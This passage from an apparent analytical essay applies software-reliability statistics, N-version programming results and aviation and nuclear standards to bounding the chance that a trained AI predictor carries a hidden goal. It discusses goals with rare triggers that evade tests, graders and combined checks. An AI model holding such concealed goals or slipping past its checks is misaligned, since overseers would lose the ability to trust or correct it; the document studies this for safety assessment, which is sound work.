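Raising the prior confidence from 0.1 to 0.99 reduces the test needed for 99.9999% confidence by less than half. For a bound of one in a billion, the test still requires more than nine billion clean queries. An assessor can avoid a test of roughly that size only if the prior confidence is already close to the target.

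The formula gives confidence in a bound on the failure rate, not confidence that the system is fault-free. Under the worst-case prior, confidence that the system is fault-free stays at 0.9 however many tests it passes, because the remaining probability is on failure rates too close to zero for any practical test to reveal. Bishop and colleagues give a formula in which this confidence approaches certainty, but it uses the prior that is worst for predicting the next failure. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that is pessimistic about one prediction can be optimistic about another. Clean tests make an assessor more confident that a system is fault-free only if the assessor can also say that a faulty one would probably have failed by now.

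### Predicting future use

For a predictor in service, the more practical question may be whether it will get through its planned use without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo start from the same single belief, θ, and look for the failure rate that would be most damaging if the system were faulty. It can't be too high, because the system would probably have failed its tests, or too low, because the system would probably survive its future use as well. If q is the failure rate of a faulty system, the chance that a system with n clean tests survives m further uses is

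(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

The worst case is the value of q that minimizes this quantity. If θ is 0.9 and the planned use is as long as the test, a faulty system at that value has slightly less than an even chance of passing the test. The next table compares the worst-case results with those from the earlier flat prior, which assigns no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

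| Planned use divided by clean tests | Flat prior | At least, if θ = 0.5 | At least, if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 50% | 90% |

A predictor's chance of survival is much better if there is a real chance that it is fault-free, especially when it will be used for about as long as it was tested. As use extends further beyond the length of the test, though, the guaranteed chance of survival falls back toward θ. A predictor with ten million clean tests and a trillion planned queries would be in the last row.

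Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) solves a more general version of this problem. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and gives each one a probability. Of all the priors that fit those probabilities, Salako and Muhammad find the one that gives the software the lowest chance of surviving the planned use. They also allow for failures during testing.

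When there are no failures, the worst-case prior has a fairly simple form. It puts each range's probability at the point in that range closest to a single critical failure rate. If the assessor adds more and narrower ranges that fit an ordinary prior, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer. The assessor can therefore see how much of the pessimism comes from beliefs they haven't stated. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the worst-case prior isn't what the assessor believes, and that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another.

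### When tests are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the outcome of one test doesn't change the probability of failure on the next. Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their model has two unknown numbers, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is followed immediately by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, successes and failures tend to come in runs.

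In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every outcome is the same as the first. The chance of n clean tests is then 1 − x, however large n is. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999. This can happen in practice if all the tests are too easy, or if a flaw in how testers judge the answers makes them miss failures. For a predictor, graders who can't recognise a goal-driven answer would have the same effect.

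If the assessor gives any probability to this sort of dependence, a long run of clean tests can eventually lower confidence in the system. In the nuclear example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability*, an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults and wants to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Salako and Zhao compare this with an assessor who is 75% confident only that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. For an equal comparison, suppose instead that both start at 70%, and that both give 5% to perfectly correlated tests and 25% to independent tests of a system that just misses the one-in-10,000 bound. Their worst-case confidence in that bound would then change as follows.

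| Clean tests | 70% prior confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 or better | 70% prior confidence that the system is fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30,000 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 300,000 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| 1 million | 0.0006 | 0.93 |

At first, clean tests mostly lower the probability that the system is bad and the tests are independent, so confidence rises in both columns. But a system that fails once in 100,000 demands is very unlikely to pass a million independent tests. If it seems to pass them, correlation between the tests becomes the better explanation, and passing correlated tests is almost no evidence that the system meets the bound.

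A fault-free system would certainly pass, so the clean run doesn't count against it. Confidence levels off at θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), where φ is the prior probability of positively correlated tests. With θ at 0.7 and φ at 0.05, that is about 0.93. The ceiling set by test-passing goals has almost the same formula, for the same reason.

A few failures can therefore support more confidence than none. Salako and Zhao consider a self-driving fleet that is supposed to have no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles. If the fleet never has a fatal event, doubts about independence eventually reduce worst-case confidence in that claim. If it has an isolated failure and then a long run without another, confidence can approach certainty. The failure shows that the outcomes are not all bound to be successes and that the monitoring can detect a failure. With more failures, the fleet has to drive further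 to reach the same confidence, and further still if they are consecutive.

This doesn't help with a claim that a system is fault-free, because one failure refutes it. Testers of a predictor might get a little of the same benefit from mistakes that don't come from goals. If graders occasionally catch an isolated error, their checking must work for at least that kind of error, though they could still miss a goal-driven answer that looks reasonable.

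### Objections to the method

One objection is that nobody can supply even the few prior beliefs the method requires. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts see few comparable products and rarely find out the true failure rate of a very reliable one. Bishop and colleagues agree that getting one or two dependable numbers from an expert is hard, and that experts are especially poor at judging very small probabilities.

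Their reply is that some beliefs are easier to support than others. An expert might say that a system is simple, that engineers have formally verified parts of it, and that they may have got it completely right. It is much harder to defend the claim that a system is too complex to be correct but will fail less than once in a billion uses. The two claims also need different evidence. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed an experiment to check the theory that predicts failure-free operation from confidence in fault-freeness. He argued that simply counting faults and failures wouldn't work, because good safety-critical software is not expected to show any. Salako and Zhao still describe eliciting priors as an open problem and recommend checking how much the results change with the prior.

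After 30,000 clean tests, an assessor with a prior of 0.9 has 99.4% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and an assessor with a prior of 0.5 has 95%, so the tests have removed most of their disagreement. For a bound of one in a billion, ten million clean tests leave the two at 90.1% and 50.2%, almost as far apart as they began. The elicitation problem is therefore most serious for the very low failure rates that matter in a widely used predictor.

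Another objection is that the method is too pessimistic, because no real assessor thinks that all faulty systems have exactly the most inconvenient failure rate. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance to the predictor being fault-free and spreads the other 10% evenly across the orders of magnitude from one failure in a trillion queries to failure every time. The assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion then starts at 0.925, and ten million clean queries raise it to 0.984. The corresponding worst-case figures were 0.900 and 0.901, so the worst-case assumption makes a large difference.

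Bishop and colleagues accept that results based on prior beliefs alone are too conservative to be useful, and Zhao says that some later results are very conservative too. Salako and Muhammad's results show that assessors can reduce this conservatism by stating more beliefs. Zhao also proposes excluding implausible priors, for instance by requiring the probabilities of nonzero failure rates to follow a smooth curve from a standard family. If the result is still very conservative, Zhao suggests that it can serve as a warning to engineers and regulators who are considering a claim based on less rigorous reasoning.

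The extra beliefs about failure rates also need support. Records of past faults could help an assessor estimate how failure rates vary among faulty programs. Nobody has similar records for hidden goals in predictors, so assuming that failure rates are spread evenly across orders of magnitude would be little more than a guess. That assumption may also be too generous, since a goal that rarely affects predictions would have the kind of failure rate that the worst-case prior assumes.

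## Where strong prior confidence could come from

Ten million tests without a failure hardly raise an assessor's worst-case confidence that a predictor fails less than once in a billion queries. To be nearly certain of this after testing, the assessor must be nearly certain of it beforehand. That prior confidence could come from a record of earlier predictors, a theory of what training produces, a formal proof, or several weaker checks combined.

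### A record of earlier successes

Suppose a training method has already produced n predictors and all of them were goal-free. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same situation for software, where a development method has met its reliability target every time. They treat each use of the method as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. An observer who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely will, after n successes in n trials, give each value a weight proportional to pⁿ. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under those weights,

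∫ pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Ten successes give 11/12, or about 0.92, and a hundred give 101/102, or about 0.99. Reducing the doubt to one in a million would take about a million successes.

Software projects are expensive, so n is usually small. Developers of predictors could get a larger n by training thousands of small networks with the same method, but the small networks may not be similar enough to the large one for their results to apply to it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a new product may differ from earlier ones in an important way that nobody has seen before, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products. They doubted that anyone could say how much an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system. The inference from earlier products is even weaker for a predictor far more capable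 than its predecessors, especially if goals are more likely to arise in more capable networks.

Even a very good record can end suddenly. Telephone switches in the United States, with a great many copies in use, reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

The rule also works only if somebody has verified the successes. If 5% of the predictors produced by some method have goals that the tests miss, a hundred predictors from that method could all have clean records. Counting those records as successes would give a 0.99 probability that the next predictor has no such goal, when the true probability is 0.95. Years of trouble-free use would be better evidence than tests, because a goal that matters must eventually affect a real answer, but someone would still have to notice the harm and trace it to the predictor.

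The rule is too pessimistic in one respect, because the flat prior gives zero probability to the method always working. Suppose the observer gives that possibility 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over p. After a hundred verified successes, the doubt about the next predictor is about one in 10,000 instead of one in 102. Most of this improvement comes from the initial 50%, and to justify that figure the observer would need some account of why the method never produces goals.

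### A theory of training

Bengio and colleagues offer such an account in their 2026 safety case. Their theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those whose guarded answers would add too much to the risk of a specified harm. The theorem groups all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct Bayesian probabilities, so predictors in the same band are about equally accurate overall.

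The bound has two factors:

- **R_shell** describes networks before training. Within each band, some fraction of the predictors that random initialisation can produce are dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
- **C_bad** describes what training does. It is a limit on how many times more common dangerous predictors can become within any band, at any step of training.

The theorem states that, at every step,

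chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

At any step, the predictor lies in exactly one band, so the proof writes the chance that it is dangerous as a sum over the bands. Each term is the chance of being in that band times the dangerous fraction among trained predictors there. That fraction is at most C_bad times the dangerous fraction before training, which is itself at most R_shell. Each term is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell times the chance of being in the band. Those chances add up to 1, so the chance that the predictor is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell.

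If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, then the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The algebra is easy to check, but it is hard to show that the two factors are small.

#### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the mental-health chatbot, where severe harm might require the predictor to approve 10,000 dangerous replies. Suppose that 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction that make them all would be

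0.01¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰’⁰⁰⁰.

They call the 1% merely illustrative, and the theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

The errors are very unlikely to be independent, because all of a network's answers come from the same weights. A single rule in the weights, such as one that lowers every harm estimate in conversations with vulnerable users, would produce all 10,000 errors. If one in a million predictors in the band contained that rule, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required.

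An appendix to the paper replaces independence with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each possible query, of which m matter for a particular harm. If every direction is equally likely, the harm-related queries receive on average a share m/d of the total squared error. The chance that they receive a larger share, v, is at most

exp[−(d/2) × (v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b)))], where b = m/d.

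If 10,000 of a million queries matter, the average share is 1%, and the chance that the share reaches 2% is less than 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

This result depends on the errors having no preferred direction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors line up with flat directions, in which a network can change a lot without much effect on its loss. If errors on the harm-related queries add little to the loss, a share of 2% might be typical. They would reduce this risk by requiring training to give safety-related queries substantial weight in the loss.

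#### Whether training makes them more common

The argument for a small C_bad relies on consequence invariance, meaning that training gets no signal about the effects of a predictor's answers. Training can therefore favour dangerous predictors only if danger happens to correlate with something that does affect the optimiser, such as the size of the gradients. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of this accidental boost to grow with the number of coordinated errors, m, rather than with the far larger number of possible queries.

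That could still be a problem. In the example with a million queries, the natural logarithm of the chance of a 2% share is about −1,957. A boost whose logarithm was only a fifth of m, or 2,000, would completely offset that rarity. Adding more irrelevant queries would hardly help as long as the harm still required only twice the average share. But if the harm required half of the predictor's total error, the logarithm of the chance would be about −807,000, and the same boost would make no practical difference.

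The argument therefore depends on how much of a predictor's error a harmful pattern has to account for, and nobody has worked this out for a specific harm. High accuracy favours the designers, because a pattern large enough to fool the guardrail would have to account for a large share of a very accurate predictor's small error.

#### What the designers concede

Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice, and that nobody has formally shown that R_shell is small for a specific scenario. They propose tests that could refute their claims about each factor. For R_shell, researchers could train many networks from different random starting points and search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none. For C_bad, researchers could check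 whether gradients and other quantities visible to the optimiser predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

Much of the difficulty with certification comes from the 3/p bound, which here applies to whole predictors instead of queries. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than one predictor in a million is dangerous would require a random sample of 3 million predictors from the band, all of them harmless, and a reliable way to recognise a dangerous one. Random initialisation almost never produces an accurate predictor, so nobody can sample the most important bands just by initialising networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest that sampling methods from statistical physics may help.

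They also offer a fallback that doesn't need C_bad. As computing power grows without limit, the predictor approaches the correct probabilities, so it becomes as safe as those probabilities would be behind the same guardrail. The fallback still assumes that the correct probabilities would be safe to use, and it gives no guarantee for real networks, which all stop short of the limit.

The theory gives a decent reason to expect that a goal would not often arise without some pressure toward it, but it would be a mistake to use 10⁻²⁰’⁰⁰⁰, or any other number from these illustrations, as a prior probability.

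### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every input its statement describes, including rare triggers that no tester would think to try. Engineers can prove, for instance, that two processes in a design will never wait for each other forever. They can also prove that a finished program meets its formal specification.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out two limits of proof. The first is that people and proof software make mistakes, and discovering that a proof is wrong doesn't show whether the system's failure rate is very low or very high. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem, and computer proof checkers have since reduced it a lot. The second limit, which remains, is that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and somebody has to judge whether that description matches reality. A bridge designer can allow for a mismatch by making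 the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no clear equivalent.

A trained network's weights and code specify exactly what it computes, which in one respect makes it easier to prove things about it. Verification tools can prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a given range. The work required grows quickly with the size of the network and the range of inputs.

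The greater difficulty is knowing what to prove, since nobody has found a condition on a network's weights that is true exactly when the network has no goals. Consequence invariance is a formal property, but useless predictors can have it and goal-free ones can lack it. The definition of a dangerous predictor is also formal, but checking it would require the exact Bayesian probability of harm over a whole deployment, and Bengio and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian inference is typically intractable. The harm would also have to be specified. Bengio and colleagues note that a specification good enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, although their own argument does not require a perfect one.

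Proof seems more promising for the ordinary software around the network. Developers could try to prove that the training program never reads records of what earlier answers caused, that it chooses among saved versions using only the fixed dataset, and that the guardrail blocks an action whenever the harm estimate exceeds the threshold. Bengio and colleagues believe it should be possible to construct a training objective that is consequence-invariant by definition.

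Such proofs would make one premise of the theory of training much more secure. They wouldn't show that training without a signal about consequences produces goal-free predictors, which is the part of the theory that most needs support. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but a very capable predictor is neither small nor well understood.

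### Several checks together

Developers might hope to combine several imperfect checks. If three checks each miss 1% of hidden goals, and their misses are independent, all three together miss only one hidden goal in a million.

Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system acts on the majority answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

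Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, there would have been only about 126 inputs with more than one failure. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

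| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs, out of a million |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined affected programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up bad habits from the same teachers. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

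Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this application, and the programs were short, with at most 1,004 lines. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding, though some people disputed the credibility of this work.

Separate teams aren't enough, partly because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, the same inputs tend to be hard for all their programs. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 100 million. The actual rate is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher even though the teams never influenced each other.

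When probabilities are small, assuming independence is more tempting and harder to check. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each run once a second, fail once in a million runs, and decide by majority vote. If failures are independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To find out, engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

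N-version programming has attracted new interest because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many programs written from one specification. Developers could similarly train several predictors and compare their answers. But if the predictors all learn from the same records by the same method, a goal that arises in one could easily arise in the others.

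Checks for hidden goals probably share difficulties as well. A goal with a rare trigger would be hard to find either by asking questions or by examining the network's activity during those questions, because the trigger would be missing in both cases. In the earlier example, three checks each miss 1% of goals. If half of those misses involve a kind of goal that defeats every check, the three checks together miss at least 0.5% of goals, which is 5,000 times the one in a million expected if the checks were independent. Adding the second and third checks then cuts the miss rate by at most half.

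Combining very different kinds of checks should work better than combining similar ones, since they are less likely to fail on the same cases. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini expected only a modest gain from combining a good development record with a long test without failures. The record supports a somewhat higher prior confidence, and the test then raises that confidence a little.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

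Suppose that one of these approaches did produce an argument for a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument has a flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

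Now take an argument that the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻¹², and suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. If r is the chance of a dangerous predictor when the argument fails, the total is at most

0.99 × 10⁻¹² + 0.01 × r.

Unless r is itself tiny, the first term adds almost nothing to the total, so an argument for 10⁻²⁰’⁰⁰⁰, or for exactly zero, would barely change it. As the table shows, the total depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw and on r.

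| Chance of a dangerous predictor if the argument fails (r) | 1% chance of a flaw | 0.1% chance of a flaw | 0.001% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

Littlewood and Strigini describe the top row as a conservative rule for engineers, who can assume that a system fails whenever an assumption behind its safety argument is false. A less conservative choice for r is the probability the assessor would give without the argument. If r is 5%, a total of one in a million requires the chance of a flaw to be at most one in 50,000.

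#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence that flaws in scientific papers are fairly common. One analysis they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying errors. These figures are a rough guide to how likely a particular argument is to be flawed, since it may get much more or much less checking than a typical paper.

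"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) divides possible flaws in an argument into those of theory, model and calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

The calculation is the strongest part of the safety case for the predictor, because anyone can check the short proof, and so could a computer. The doubts are about the model, such as whether a predictor's errors really have no preferred direction, and about the theory of what training does. Suppose an assessor were 95% confident in each of three premises, for example that dangerous predictors are rare, that training has a limited effect and that the data are neutral. If the three doubts were independent, the assessor would have about a 14%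 doubt about the whole argument.

In particle physics, an argument that a risk was very low turned out to be flawed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started up, physicists estimated the risk that it would produce a form of matter able to destroy the Earth at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. They relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for billions of years. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that any observers would find their own planet intact, even in a universe where most planets are destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 10⁻¹² a year. The risk was therefore not larger than physicists had estimated, but nobody knew that the estimate had survived a flaw in its argument until Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw.

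#### Replies

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower the probability of disaster as easily as raise it. But when the argument gives a probability of one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher.

Another objection is that no argument is free of doubt, so the reasoning would make every risk look unacceptable. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments can shrink the doubt. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that gave three reasons not to fear black holes, with the second and third each covering cases where the previous one fails. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, any that didn't evaporate should keep their electric charge, and natural ones would then have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies long ago without destroying them. Third, stable and neutral ones would either grow too slowly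 to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

The arguments for a goal-free predictor don't back each other up in this way. A proof about the training software supports a premise of the theory of training, so it provides little assurance if the theory is wrong. If two arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be only one in 10,000. But experience with N-version programming is a reason to be cautious about multiplying those figures, since researchers working on the same problem may overlook the same thing.

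Critics have also said that the reasoning would rule out even harmless acts. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, yet people shouldn't stop dropping pencils. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism for this, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. They also accept that people can sometimes trust very small probabilities, as with lotteries, where the mechanism is simple. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a similar worry about AI, that a large enough claimed disaster would justify prohibiting almost anything, by pointing out that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. The reply about the pencil can't be used to dismiss the risk that a predictor has a goal, because there is a plausible mechanism by which training could produce one.

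Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own argument. They suppose a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The strongest reply concerns r, the probability of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. A flaw doesn't make disaster likely, as the collider case illustrates. Someone with good separate reasons to put r at one in a million could tolerate a 1% chance of a flaw and still reach one in 100 million. Physicists may be in that position. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, and even if that figure is unreliable, similar collisions have happened many times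 in nature. Very capable predictors have no comparable natural record, and Bengio himself proposes building one because AI systems have already acquired goals that nobody intended.

Engineers can also try to reduce the doubt without quantifying it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend writing a safety argument in which, as far as possible, each step follows logically from the claims below it. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons why a step or a piece of evidence might fail, and build a case for the opposite conclusion. Belief in the system's safety is justified when they have dealt with every objection they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will survive, but the reviewers must have examined and consciously accepted them.

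One of their tools is a measure of whether a piece of evidence separates a claim from its rival:

(chance of the evidence under the claim − chance under the rival) / (sum of the two chances).

If the claim is "the predictor is goal-free" and the rival is "it has a test-passing goal", a clean test result has a probability of 1 under both. The measure is therefore zero, and the reviewer knows to look for other evidence.

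The method should catch many flaws, and designers of a predictor would benefit from using it. But a collider ran for five years before anyone noticed the flaw in its safety argument, so even a thorough search that finds nothing leaves some chance that the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning numbers to such judgements, but an assessor who needs to claim a one-in-a-million risk still has to estimate the chance that the argument is wrong.

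## The confidence attainable for a predictor beside aviation and nuclear requirements

Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to show regulators that disasters are rare enough, and much of their equipment runs on software. Their numerical targets are a natural standard for a predictor, but they are easy to misread because the units differ and very little of the evidence that they are met comes from testing.

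### What aviation requires

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often each kind of equipment failure may occur on an airliner, and the limit gets stricter as the consequences get worse. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the limits as average probabilities per flight hour.

| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
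| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same limits in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The average is the number of times engineers expect the failure to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

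The strictest limit goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, so they wanted systems to cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Because adding up every hazard proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁷/100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. EASA describes the figure of a hundred as arbitrary.

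Littlewood and Strigini cited a 10% chance of a failure in 1,000 aircraft over 30 years for a system at this limit, which implies about 100 million flight hours. If each aircraft really had a hundred such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophes. The FAA says that the limits are not goals for accident rates. It has kept them because airliners built to these limits and the accompanying design rules remain acceptably safe in service.

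The design rules matter as much as the numerical limit. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. The rules also limit latent failures, which nobody notices until something else goes wrong. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part fails unnoticed about four times per million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 4 in 1,000. A second part has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of failing during a two-and-a-half-hour flight. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a billion, but the design still breaks the rules because the chance of the latent failure must be no more than 1 in 1,000.

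A hidden goal, like a latent failure, can be present for a long time with no visible effect. Mechanics can find a failed part by inspecting it, but no one has an equivalent inspection for goals.

### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to failures that engineers can treat statistically, such as a valve sticking or a wire breaking. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the requirement excluded software faults, even though software already performed some of the most critical functions on the aircraft.

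Aviation software follows a separate standard, DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA completed in 2011. It gives no guidance on models that predict a program's reliability from how it was developed, because the available methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in Holloway, 2015, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*). The standard also warns safety engineers not to treat a software level as a failure rate, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

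The levels run from A to E, according to the worst effect misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. Level A has the strictest objectives and Level E has none. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's implicit argument in *Explicate '78*. At Level D, developers must show that the detailed software requirements properly reflect the requirements for the whole system, and that the finished program meets them. They must also show adequate planning, verification, quality assurance and version control. Level C adds an even more detailed set of requirements and the software's design, and Levels B and A require some of the checking to be independent.

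The FAA accepts this approach, which it calls development assurance, because exhaustive tests of a complex system are impossible or impractical. The rigour depends on how severe a failure could be. Rushby wanted to check the theory that following the standard gives assessors their confidence that the software is fault-free. If the theory is right, aviation does make a probabilistic judgement about software, without requiring anyone to state the probability.

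Development assurance would be hard to apply to a predictor. Holloway and Graydon observe that the argument in DO-178C relies heavily on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. "The predictor must have no goals" is clear enough in English, but developers can't break it down into requirements for individual weights, because training sets the weights. They could usefully apply the standard's methods to the program that runs the network and to the software that prepares its data, but a hidden goal would be in the weights.

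### What nuclear regulators accept

A reactor's protection system rarely has to act. Its job is to shut the reactor down when something else has gone wrong, so engineers measure its failures per demand, meaning per occasion when a shutdown is needed.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) that a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand is the lowest anyone can justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Without a robust justification, an operator may claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands. ONR accepts that better software engineering could one day support a stronger claim than 10⁻⁴, if someone makes an adequate case.

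Testing can feasibly show that a system fails no more than 10⁻⁴ times per demand. The usual calculation requires about 30,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, and ONR gives a figure of about 46,000 for 99%. For a best estimate in a model of the whole plant, ONR suggests that 50% confidence may be enough, which takes about 7,000. A system with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would have an even chance of passing that shorter test.

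Even so, ONR treats the tests as supporting evidence. For the main case, developers have to show that they followed excellent practice from specification to commissioning, and a separate team has to examine the finished system using different methods. If that team finds many faults, they cast doubt on the whole development process, and fixing them doesn't fully remove that doubt. Nuclear regulators from several countries likewise hold, in a common position that ONR publishes, that a safety assessment cannot consist only of verifying and testing the finished code.

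Under ONR's conditions for a valid statistical test, the tests must represent real demands in the right proportions, and the system must start each one in the same state. ONR also warns that the "oracle" that decides whether each result was correct can be difficult to build. A predictor with no memory easily meets the second condition, but building an oracle for it is the familiar problem of grading its answers.

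#### Combining systems

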